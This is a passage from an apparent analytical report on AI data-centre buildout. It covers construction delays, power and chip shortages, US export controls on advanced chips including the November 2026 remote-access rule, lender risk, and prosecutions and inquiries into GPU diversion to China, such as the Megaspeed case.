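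FERC also limits what grid operators can do. PJM, the largest of them, wanted to cut power at times to large users that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM must, however, offer new kinds of service to data centres that sit beside a power plant and agree to limit what they take from the grid. A firm that can pause some of its computing might get connected sooner this way.

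### How much announced capacity is late

The best available measurement of data-centre delays comes from Sightline Climate, a research firm that sells its data. It tracks 777 data centres larger than 50 MW, announced since 2024, through construction, grid-connection and permitting milestones. Sightline Climate (2026) found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was late, and that developers of another 10% of projects had pushed back their opening dates. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) instead gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects. Few projects were cancelled outright; Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports nine in the database. The figures appear to be global, and no equally good measurement covers the United States alone.

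The better-known claim that up to half of 2026 capacity will be late is a forecast. Sightline expected at least 16 GW of capacity in 2026, found about 5 GW under construction and predicted that 30 to 50% of the total would be late. If work on the other 11 GW had not begun, nearly 70% should be late, because construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline may have assumed that its count of construction sites was incomplete. Patrizio describes a July report by the energy firm Currence with the same 777 sites and the same forecast, so it probably uses the same data and isn't independent evidence for the forecast.

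Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the forecast mostly covers speculative projects that no careful analyst expected in 2026. They say satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction for the two largest hyperscalers alone. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counts 15.9 GW under construction in the United States in September 2025, which gives them some support, though the count includes sites due after 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues' own forecast of hyperscalers' 2026 capacity in North America changed by only about 1% in six months. But they had excluded doubtful projects from the start, so its stability doesn't show that developers kept their promises.

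SynMax, a satellite-data company, separately estimates that about 40% of US sites may finish more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied that their schedules had slipped. SynMax's figure is also a prediction, so Sightline's 26% for 2025 remains the better guide to how often large projects run late. The risk of delay is probably higher for a developer's first site.

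In September ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sorted large-user projects totalling about 497 GW, put 13% of that capacity in its top tier and excluded 61% from Batch Zero. The excluded projects have not necessarily been cancelled, but their exclusion suggests that a place in the queue is weak evidence of a future cluster. Power plants are often delayed too. Poleg, who compares developers' successive filings to the federal Energy Information Administration, found in July 2026 that 45% of planned generating capacity was due later than its developers had first promised.

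### Power or chips

A firm starting from nothing in the United States usually waits longer for power than for chips. New orders for Nvidia's GPUs reportedly take 14 to 40 weeks, while a large transformer takes about three years. Chips may be the tighter limit for a firm that already has a powered site. SpaceX, for example, has turbines and a grid connection at Colossus 2 but may not get all the racks it wants for 2027. People often disagree about which shortage matters more because they have different buyers in mind.

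Whether chips or power is the tighter limit also depends on the year. GPUs were more obviously scarce in 2023, when demand for the H100 jumped. Both are scarce in 2026, though Knuhtsen and colleagues think hyperscalers are still finding ways around power shortages. Power could become the tighter limit in 2027. One analyst projects 96,000 Vera Rubin racks for that year, which would need about 23 GW of IT power. That is as much as all the data-centre capacity Arnold counted under construction worldwide in September 2025. Developers have started more sites since then, but other chips will need some of that capacity.

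In Arnold's count, the Americas had 17 GW under construction at 311 sites, or about 55 MW per site. Europe, the Middle East and Africa had 2.9 GW and Asia-Pacific had 3.2 GW, both averaging 11 MW per site. Most of the evidence on power shortages at large clusters therefore comes from the United States. A newcomer in Texas or northern Virginia may now have more trouble getting permission and a grid connection than getting GPUs. In China and the Gulf, a firm can have a powered site and still lack chips, because US export rules restrict who may receive them.

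## Export-control law and whom it affects

A firm that builds a cluster in Texas needs no US export licence for its chips. If it builds in Malaysia, its supplier can usually ship without a licence but has to report each transaction. A Singaporean firm needs a licence for its chips there. A data centre in Norway may need one if it has even a single Chinese customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. It considers where the chips are going, where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered and, since 19 November 2026, who will use the computing power.

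### How US law reaches chips made abroad

US export rules apply even to a rack that reaches a European data centre without entering the United States, which is possible because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the rules cover goods of US origin, goods shipped from the United States, and foreign goods with at least 25% US content, or 10% for sanctioned countries. They also cover some foreign goods that are the direct product of US technology or equipment. This "foreign direct product" rule matters most for AI chips, because chip designers depend on US software and chip factories on US machines.

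A chip covered by US export controls stays covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review (2026). The controls therefore apply to a Taiwanese company that ships a rack containing such chips to Thailand (a reexport) and to a Thai company that passes the rack to another user in Thailand (an in-country transfer). Either can require a licence, just as an export from the United States can.

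### Total processing performance

The rules identify controlled chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Multiplying by the bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, since a chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. If a chip has several modes, the formula uses the one with the highest result, excluding the faster figures that manufacturers quote for data with many zeros.

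An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-and-add steps a second, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750. TechCrunch probably rounded the H100's TPP to 16,000.

Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. The table converts the H100-equivalents used earlier into TPP:

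| GPU | TPP per GPU | GPUs that reach 12,000,000 TPP | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | – |
| GB200 | about 40,000 | about 300 | 4.2 |
| Rubin | about 138,500 | about 87 | 1.2 |

The number of Rubin GPUs could be even lower if their 4-bit mode gives a higher TPP. A customer could rent 758 H100s for about $18–20 million a year at the May 2026 prices estimated earlier, so the threshold applies even to customers far too small to train a leading model.

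A chip falls in the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from avoiding the limit by splitting one fast processor into several small ones. Every accelerator priced in the earlier cost estimates is well above the 4,800 limit. Separate entries cover somewhat slower chips and the computers that contain them.

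### Destination, headquarters and parent company

Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, whoever the buyer was. The new rule raises the number to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The strictest treatment applies to Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

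A Chinese company could easily avoid a control based only on destination by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Japan. Since November 2023, exporters have therefore also needed a licence, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS usually refuses licences for direct sales to these countries and companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its license review policy for exports of some older chips to China in January 2026. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS now decides applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The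 H200 meets both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but each GPU in a GB200 rack has nearly twice the permitted TPP.

The exporter also has to certify that US customers have enough supply, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and provide safeguards on customers and remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that Trump announced a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before going to China, so the tariff probably raises their price there.

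Chinese demand for the H200 fell after the licensing policy became more lenient, which left Nvidia with the excess stock mentioned earlier. The more lenient policy is therefore not evidence that Chinese firms are getting many chips.

### The Diffusion Rule and the gap it left

In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a far broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 close allies and limits on how much computing power many other countries could import. It would also have controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of some advanced AI models.

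Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the default allocation as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that made security commitments to the United States could get up to twice that. A single cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore have used up even the doubled allocation.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports, but BIS left it in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule had moved part of the headquarters requirement to another section, so companies asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that part too, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

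On 31 May 2026 BIS said that the headquarters requirement was still in force, even for buyers physically outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that data-centre operators otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

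Earlier export controls did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while Chinese firms rented computing power from nearby data centres. BIS had warned in 2025 that training models for Chinese companies could raise suspicion of military or weapons use, but this warning was weaker than a general licence requirement. The November 2026 rule was meant to close this gap.

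### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and control on model weights. It calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors but keeps the existing technical categories. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply now while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

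Under the main new control, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It applies in any foreign country, including close allies. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's GPUs among linked sites.

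The control also covers computing power supplied indirectly. If a Norwegian data centre rents GPUs to a Swiss company that uses them to train a model for a Chinese firm, the computing power can count towards the threshold. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warns that the introduction to the rule seems to contradict this by requiring operators of such systems to get a licence after 90 days.

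As worded, the licence requirement covers shipments to the whole data centre, not only the chips the Chinese customer will use. If that reading is right, a site planned for 100,000 Rubin GPUs could need a licence for all of them because one Chinese customer rents 90. BIS decides these applications case by case but has not explained how it will weigh them. A firm that plans to serve such a customer therefore cannot be sure of getting the rest of its chips on time.

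Suppliers must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change of customers may require one.

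The checks cover more than headquarters. A cloud company based in Singapore but controlled by Chinese investors might pass a headquarters test, and it is unclear how BIS would treat it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule's notes to mean that a company can be an ultimate parent through control as well as ownership. A new firm with large Chinese shareholders may have trouble getting chips even if it turns out not to need a licence, because its supplier has to investigate.

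**Existing services.** A data centre that already provided this much computing power to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule refers here to "significant" computing power without defining it, though BIS probably means the same threshold. It is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies on time and gets no answer. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

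Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to users who have no licence to receive them. BIS can add more countries to this list. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Each report lists the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

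Most shipments of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. No licence is needed if the recipient and every end user are on the regulations' list of approved entities. Holland & Knight describe the licence requirement as new, while Legal 500 describes it as preserving favourable treatment that the UAE received in July 2026. Both could be right if July's changes removed the UAE from the groups that normally need a licence. For a project such as Stargate UAE, the list is more useful evidence than a statement of support from two governments.

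### Five lawful cases

| Case | Is a licence needed? | Who must seek it? |
|---|---|---|
| A US firm builds in Texas | No | Nobody |
| The same firm builds in Malaysia | Usually no, but the exporter must file monthly reports | Nobody, unless a customer triggers the data-centre control |
| A Singaporean firm builds in Malaysia | Yes | The exporter |
| A Norwegian data centre gives a Chinese customer more than 12,000,000 TPP | Yes | The exporter for new chips, the data centre for chips it already has |
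| A start-up orders its own advanced AI chip | No if it counts as an approved or authorised designer, otherwise yes | The chip factory or packaging company |

If a US firm builds its cluster in Texas, nobody exports the chips, so the controls don't apply even if a foreign company assembled the racks. The firm could apparently also rent those GPUs to a Chinese company without triggering the November rule, which covers exports, reexports and transfers inside a foreign country. It would still have to obey sanctions law and the separate restrictions on helping foreign military and weapons programmes. It would need to check the rules again if it later moved the GPUs abroad or sold them to a foreign buyer.

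**The US firm in Malaysia.** The exemption for US-headquartered companies covers only the five-country requirement. WilmerHale notes that the data-centre control has no exception for sites run by US firms, so the firm needs a licence if it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers. If it buys the racks in the United States and ships them itself, it is also the exporter and must file the reports.

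Other rules could affect the Malaysian site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that Trump has spoken of possible restrictions on data centres that US companies run abroad, though it is unclear whether a policy will follow. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

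The Singaporean firm in Malaysia needs a licensed supplier, which could be Nvidia, a server maker or a reseller, even if all the firm's customers are Malaysian banks. When deciding whether to grant a licence, BIS considers US national security, how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls, and how closely it cooperates with BIS. If the firm buys used GPUs that are already in Malaysia, the seller needs the licence because it is transferring them to a new user.

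The firm could avoid the five-country licence requirement by building elsewhere, such as in Norway, because the requirement depends on the shipment's destination and not on the firm being Singaporean. If it stays in Malaysia, outsiders will struggle to check its licence status, because BIS normally keeps applications confidential. A purchase announcement that does not mention a licence is weak evidence that the racks will arrive.

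Norway is a close US ally, so a data centre there can buy advanced chips for ordinary customers without a licence. Once a Chinese customer is due to receive more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), the supplier needs a licence for new shipments. If the GPUs are already in Norway when the customer arrives, the data centre itself must apply for the licence, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the change of use as a transfer even if the GPUs don't move.

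BIS says that the 2023 headquarters requirement already applied when a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, which it defines as using more than 50% of the computing power. The law firms' accounts include no minimum size for this test. If BIS's interpretation is correct, a data centre with 500 H100s that rented 300 of them to a Chinese company could have breached this requirement, even though it would be below the new threshold.

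A start-up might design its own accelerator and hire TSMC to make it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required chip factories to presume that many advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips. The presumption makes it harder for a customer to order an AI accelerator under a false description. A factory could overcome it in several ways, such as by confirming the characteristics of the finished chip.

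The November rule removes two of those options for designers based in, or with an ultimate parent in, countries to which exports need a licence. It also requires a licence to ship a controlled chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised". BIS approves individual companies, while designers from Taiwan and certain countries, mostly close US partners, can be authorised. Israel is not one of those countries, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

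A start-up from the United States or a close ally can probably qualify, but it should confirm that it does before paying for a chip design. The factory, or the company that packages and tests the chip, must apply for any licence, although the start-up loses the most if BIS refuses.

### What a private buyer must do inside the United States

A private US company can buy 100,000 GPUs for use in the United States without asking BIS for permission. It still needs the permits described in the last section, and it must not transfer controlled chips to prohibited users abroad. It should also check whether the 25% tariff applies. The tariff on $11.1 billion of imported racks would be nearly $2.8 billion, but Pillsbury says there are various exemptions for chips that support the domestic supply chain.

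For a short time, owners of very large clusters also had to report them. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies to disclose the existence, location and total computing power of such clusters. The initial definition covered machines in one data centre, joined by a fast network, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second for AI training. At the H100's 8-bit speed, that is about 50,000 GPUs.

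In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the executive order's cluster reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, and no general federal duty to report a cluster appears to have replaced it. State AI laws do not impose one either. California's SB 53, for example, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It does not cover a company that owns a cluster and only rents it out.

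BIS may therefore know more about a US company's cluster in Malaysia than about a larger one in Texas. The monthly reports for Malaysia list the number of GPUs and their TPP, but nobody has to file anything comparable for Texas. If a private firm can't produce a federal registration for a US cluster, that is not evidence that the cluster doesn't exist.

### Whether BIS can control remote access

Lawyers disagree about whether Congress has given BIS the power to control rented computing. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider does not ship goods, software or technology to the user. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the new rule appears to go beyond that position, at least where it requires permission to provide the service itself.

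On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign users' cloud access to controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS supported the bill, which has not become law. A company challenging the rule could cite the bill and BIS's support for it as evidence that existing law doesn't give BIS the power it now claims.

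BIS can argue that it is still controlling physical chips. It has long restricted exports based on what the recipient will do with them, and renting chips to a Chinese company is one such use. This argument is strongest for a new shipment, which the supplier can refuse to send. It is weaker when a data centre that already has its GPUs signs a new customer, because no chips cross a border and BIS has to treat the change of customer as a transfer of the machines.

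BIS's claim about past conduct is harder to defend. BIS says its 2023 requirement for chips exported "for an entity" based in a listed country always covered chips bought mainly to serve such a company remotely. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A National Law Review article mocks the claim, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing and many companies had acted as though such rentals were lawful. A court may be reluctant to punish a company for following a reading that BIS's cloud guidance seemed to support.

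No court appears to have ruled on the question. US courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, which helps a challenger. But the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes these rules, exempts BIS from much of the ordinary process for judicial review, making a case harder to bring. A cloud company that depends on US chips also has reason to avoid a fight with BIS, which licenses them. It is safer for new firms to plan on the rule being enforced, even though courts may strike down parts of it.

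### The risk to lenders

Lenders to foreign data centres now have to consider whether the borrower can lawfully receive its chips and serve its customers. If a loan is backed by a contract with a Chinese company that is due to provide half of the data centre's revenue, and BIS refuses a licence, the borrower could lose that income while still owing the full loan.

A delay can be expensive even if BIS eventually grants the licence. In the earlier example, the owner of a 100,000-GPU cluster pays $1.97 billion a year on its chip loan. If it had already drawn the whole loan, it would owe nearly $1 billion in payments during a six-month wait for a licence, before the cluster earned anything. Lenders can limit this expense by releasing the money only after BIS issues the licence, but the supplier may then sell the chips to a buyer who can pay sooner.

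The law firm Katten advises lenders to examine a data centre's customers before they lend and to treat export violations as a possible default. It also recommends contracts that ban use by restricted companies and let the operator audit customers, suspend service or end the agreement. Older contracts may not give an operator the right to ask who its customers' customers are.

The rules also affect what the lender can recover after a default. A lender can sell GPUs in Texas to another US owner without an export licence. If it seizes racks in Malaysia, it will probably need a licence to sell them to a Malaysian or Singaporean buyer, while a sale to a US-headquartered company requires only the monthly report. Because fewer buyers could take the racks quickly, a cautious lender would finance a smaller share of their price in Malaysia than in Texas.

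## Court cases and investigations of diverted chips

Some buyers have obtained controlled chips without the licences described above. Since 2025, US prosecutors have charged at least 16 people over the diversion of Nvidia GPUs to China. The largest case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers, less than a quarter of what the racks in the 100,000-GPU example would cost. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that has attracted the most suspicion.

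### Six US prosecutions

Prosecutors usually give values in dollars. The table converts these into numbers of GPUs at the earlier prices of $32,000 for an H100 and $56,000 for an H200. The true numbers could be lower, because smuggled chips often cost more and some of the servers may have held chips not subject to export controls.

| Defendants | Charged | Value or quantity alleged | Rough number of GPUs | Status |
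|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (Super Micro) | March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted in a few weeks | 45,000–78,000 bought, 9,000–16,000 diverted in those weeks | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Lui | October 2026 | Over $300 million | 5,400–9,400 | Charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | $170 million ordered | None delivered | Charged |
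| Hsu and his company, with two others charged separately | 2025 | At least $160 million exported or attempted | 2,900–5,000 | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two more shipments stopped | 400 | Charged |
| Geng and Yang (ALX Solutions) | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Up to about 3,000 | Charged, with one probable sentence |

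The first case involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The defendants are co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Steven Chang and contractor Willy Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy the servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the group lied about who would use the servers and then sent many of them to China.

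Prosecutors say only that "massive quantities" went to China, and the one sum they specify is at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. But news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea doesn't prove the full amount or the case against the others. Liaw denied the charges in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court has moved his trial to March 2027 because Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that could produce documents useful to his defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

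Super Micro is not a defendant. The company says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as the recipient of the servers. Alibaba denies this.

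In the clearest conviction, a smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the H100s and H200s that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. More than $50 million for the purchases came from China. The local US attorney said the authorities had stopped about $100 million of GPUs from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). If the $160 million and $100 million figures cover the same goods, about $60 million of GPUs left the country, which would be 1,100 to 1,900 GPUs.

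The newest US case is against Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. Prosecutors accuse him and others of sending servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and say the Chinese government was among the buyers (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The case has not gone to trial.

In the Florida case, a company registered as a property business allegedly bought GPUs to send to China. Prosecutors say 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, arrived there. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

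### How the cases came to light

Prosecutors rarely disclose what first made them suspicious, but some court papers show which records they relied on. In the ALX Solutions case, investigators compared export records with payments. The company had made at least 21 shipments to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia, but companies in Hong Kong and China paid it (US Department of Justice, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). In June 2026, a court in the same Californian district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough (2026), *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The person sentenced was probably one of the two ALX defendants.

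The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes two failed attempts to buy servers. In October 2023 a man who claimed to represent a Thai company placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, and later paid more than $20 million towards it. The seller noticed that one of the people involved ran a company based in China. The chipmaker then could not verify the Thai customer, so the sale fell through. A second attempt in 2024, for 500 servers, also failed.

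These checks don't always work. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived the manufacturer's own auditors and, later, a US government inspector. A company's statement that its supplier or a government has inspected its servers is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) covers a case in which the defendants allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that their own companies would use the servers they were buying. Three of the defendants' companies belong to a group called Aperia. Police have frozen a house worth about S$55 million, which they say one defendant bought partly with criminal proceeds.

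The Singaporean charges concern what the accused told their suppliers, so a conviction would show that they named a false buyer, but not necessarily that a Chinese company got the chips in the servers. In Taiwan, prosecutors have indicted nine people over exports of the B300, a more recent GPU than any in the US cases.

### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed International rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It began in Singapore in 2015 as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese video game developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. By November 2023, records no longer listed her as a director, and her shares had passed to an entity owned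 by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman.

The company's assets then rose about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press. That implies it had about $33 million in assets in late 2023. Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024.

Megaspeed could not have bought billions of dollars of equipment out of that revenue, so most of the money must have come from shareholders, lenders, suppliers offering credit or customers paying in advance. The published figures do not identify them. A new cluster earns nothing until its machines are running, so low revenue alone is not suspicious. But the neoclouds described earlier could name large customers or lenders when they grew this quickly.

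Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. The Washington research group C4ADS traced the shares to a Singaporean company called SwiftData but could not establish who ultimately controlled it, according to Financial Express' *Alice Huang barred from Singapore*. C4ADS believed that Alice Huang might have kept some influence. The share register suggested that she had sold all her shares, but Singapore's government later described her as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers at the time of the government's investigation.

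Journalists found little sign of a multi-billion-dollar business at the registered addresses. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, could not find Tan, and the address of another company he owned was a co-working space that had no record of the company. These findings raise doubts about who was in charge, but they are weak evidence of where the GPUs were, because a cloud company's machines are normally far from its office.

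In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov describes 7Road as backed by state investors. If Chinese public money paid for Megaspeed's servers, Megaspeed was not privately funded in the sense used here. No published account has established whether public money was used.

### Megaspeed's purchases and customers

The largest figures come from the *New York Times*, which reported that Megaspeed had bought nearly $5 billion of Nvidia chips and other hardware over three years, according to International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. Nearly $2 billion of the chips were in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely.

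At the prices used above, $2 billion would buy 36,000 to 62,000 GPUs and $5 billion would buy 89,000 to 156,000. Megaspeed may therefore have bought about as many GPUs as the cluster in the example contains, though older and much slower ones. The $5 billion includes other hardware, so the true number is probably near or below the low end.

Megaspeed faces two separate accusations. The first is that it let Chinese companies rent GPUs that stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia. Most companies treated such rentals as lawful at the time, though BIS now disputes that in some cases. The second is that it shipped GPUs to China, which would clearly have required a licence. The *Times* figure of nearly $2 billion supports the first accusation and counts against the second for those chips, since they were apparently still in Southeast Asia.

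That leaves about $3 billion of reported purchases, which helps explain why investigators want to know where each server is. The remaining servers did not necessarily go to China, because Megaspeed could have installed them elsewhere, sold them lawfully or still been waiting for them.

### What the inquiries have found

In February 2025, Singapore began investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when buying servers. Police wanted to know whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. On 24 June 2025, BIS inspected shipments at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police questioned her the same day and took her passport, as Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang* reports.

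In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed the suspected offences, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at the company. They gave her a stern warning and returned her passport, and Singapore barred her from coming back. The investigation was not about espionage. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six individuals were continuing in November 2026, according to The Standard's *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*.

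Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent and that US authorities had given limited help in getting more cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*). The dispute may help explain the slow progress, because Singapore's police can examine what a buyer declared there but need records from suppliers and other governments to trace the servers afterwards. In November, Malaysia announced its own investigation into whether Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had sent chips on to another country.

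The US government reportedly began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It has announced no charges, as International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* notes, and BIS has published no finding from its inspection. After more than two years, the public evidence that Megaspeed shipped chips to China remains weak. That could mean the company didn't do it, or that investigators are still building a case across several countries.

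Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and it says Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025. In November 2026 it hired outside lawyers to investigate and announced a "comprehensive census" of its chips by a US law firm. A full count could support the denial better than another statement, if the firm publishes the results and someone independent can check them.

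### Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed became widely known because of its former chief executive's relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder. She shares his surname, but they are not related. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between them and had determined that she was passing information to Beijing.

The allegation comes from an intelligence assessment reported by a newspaper, and no court has tested it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. China called the allegation unsubstantiated.

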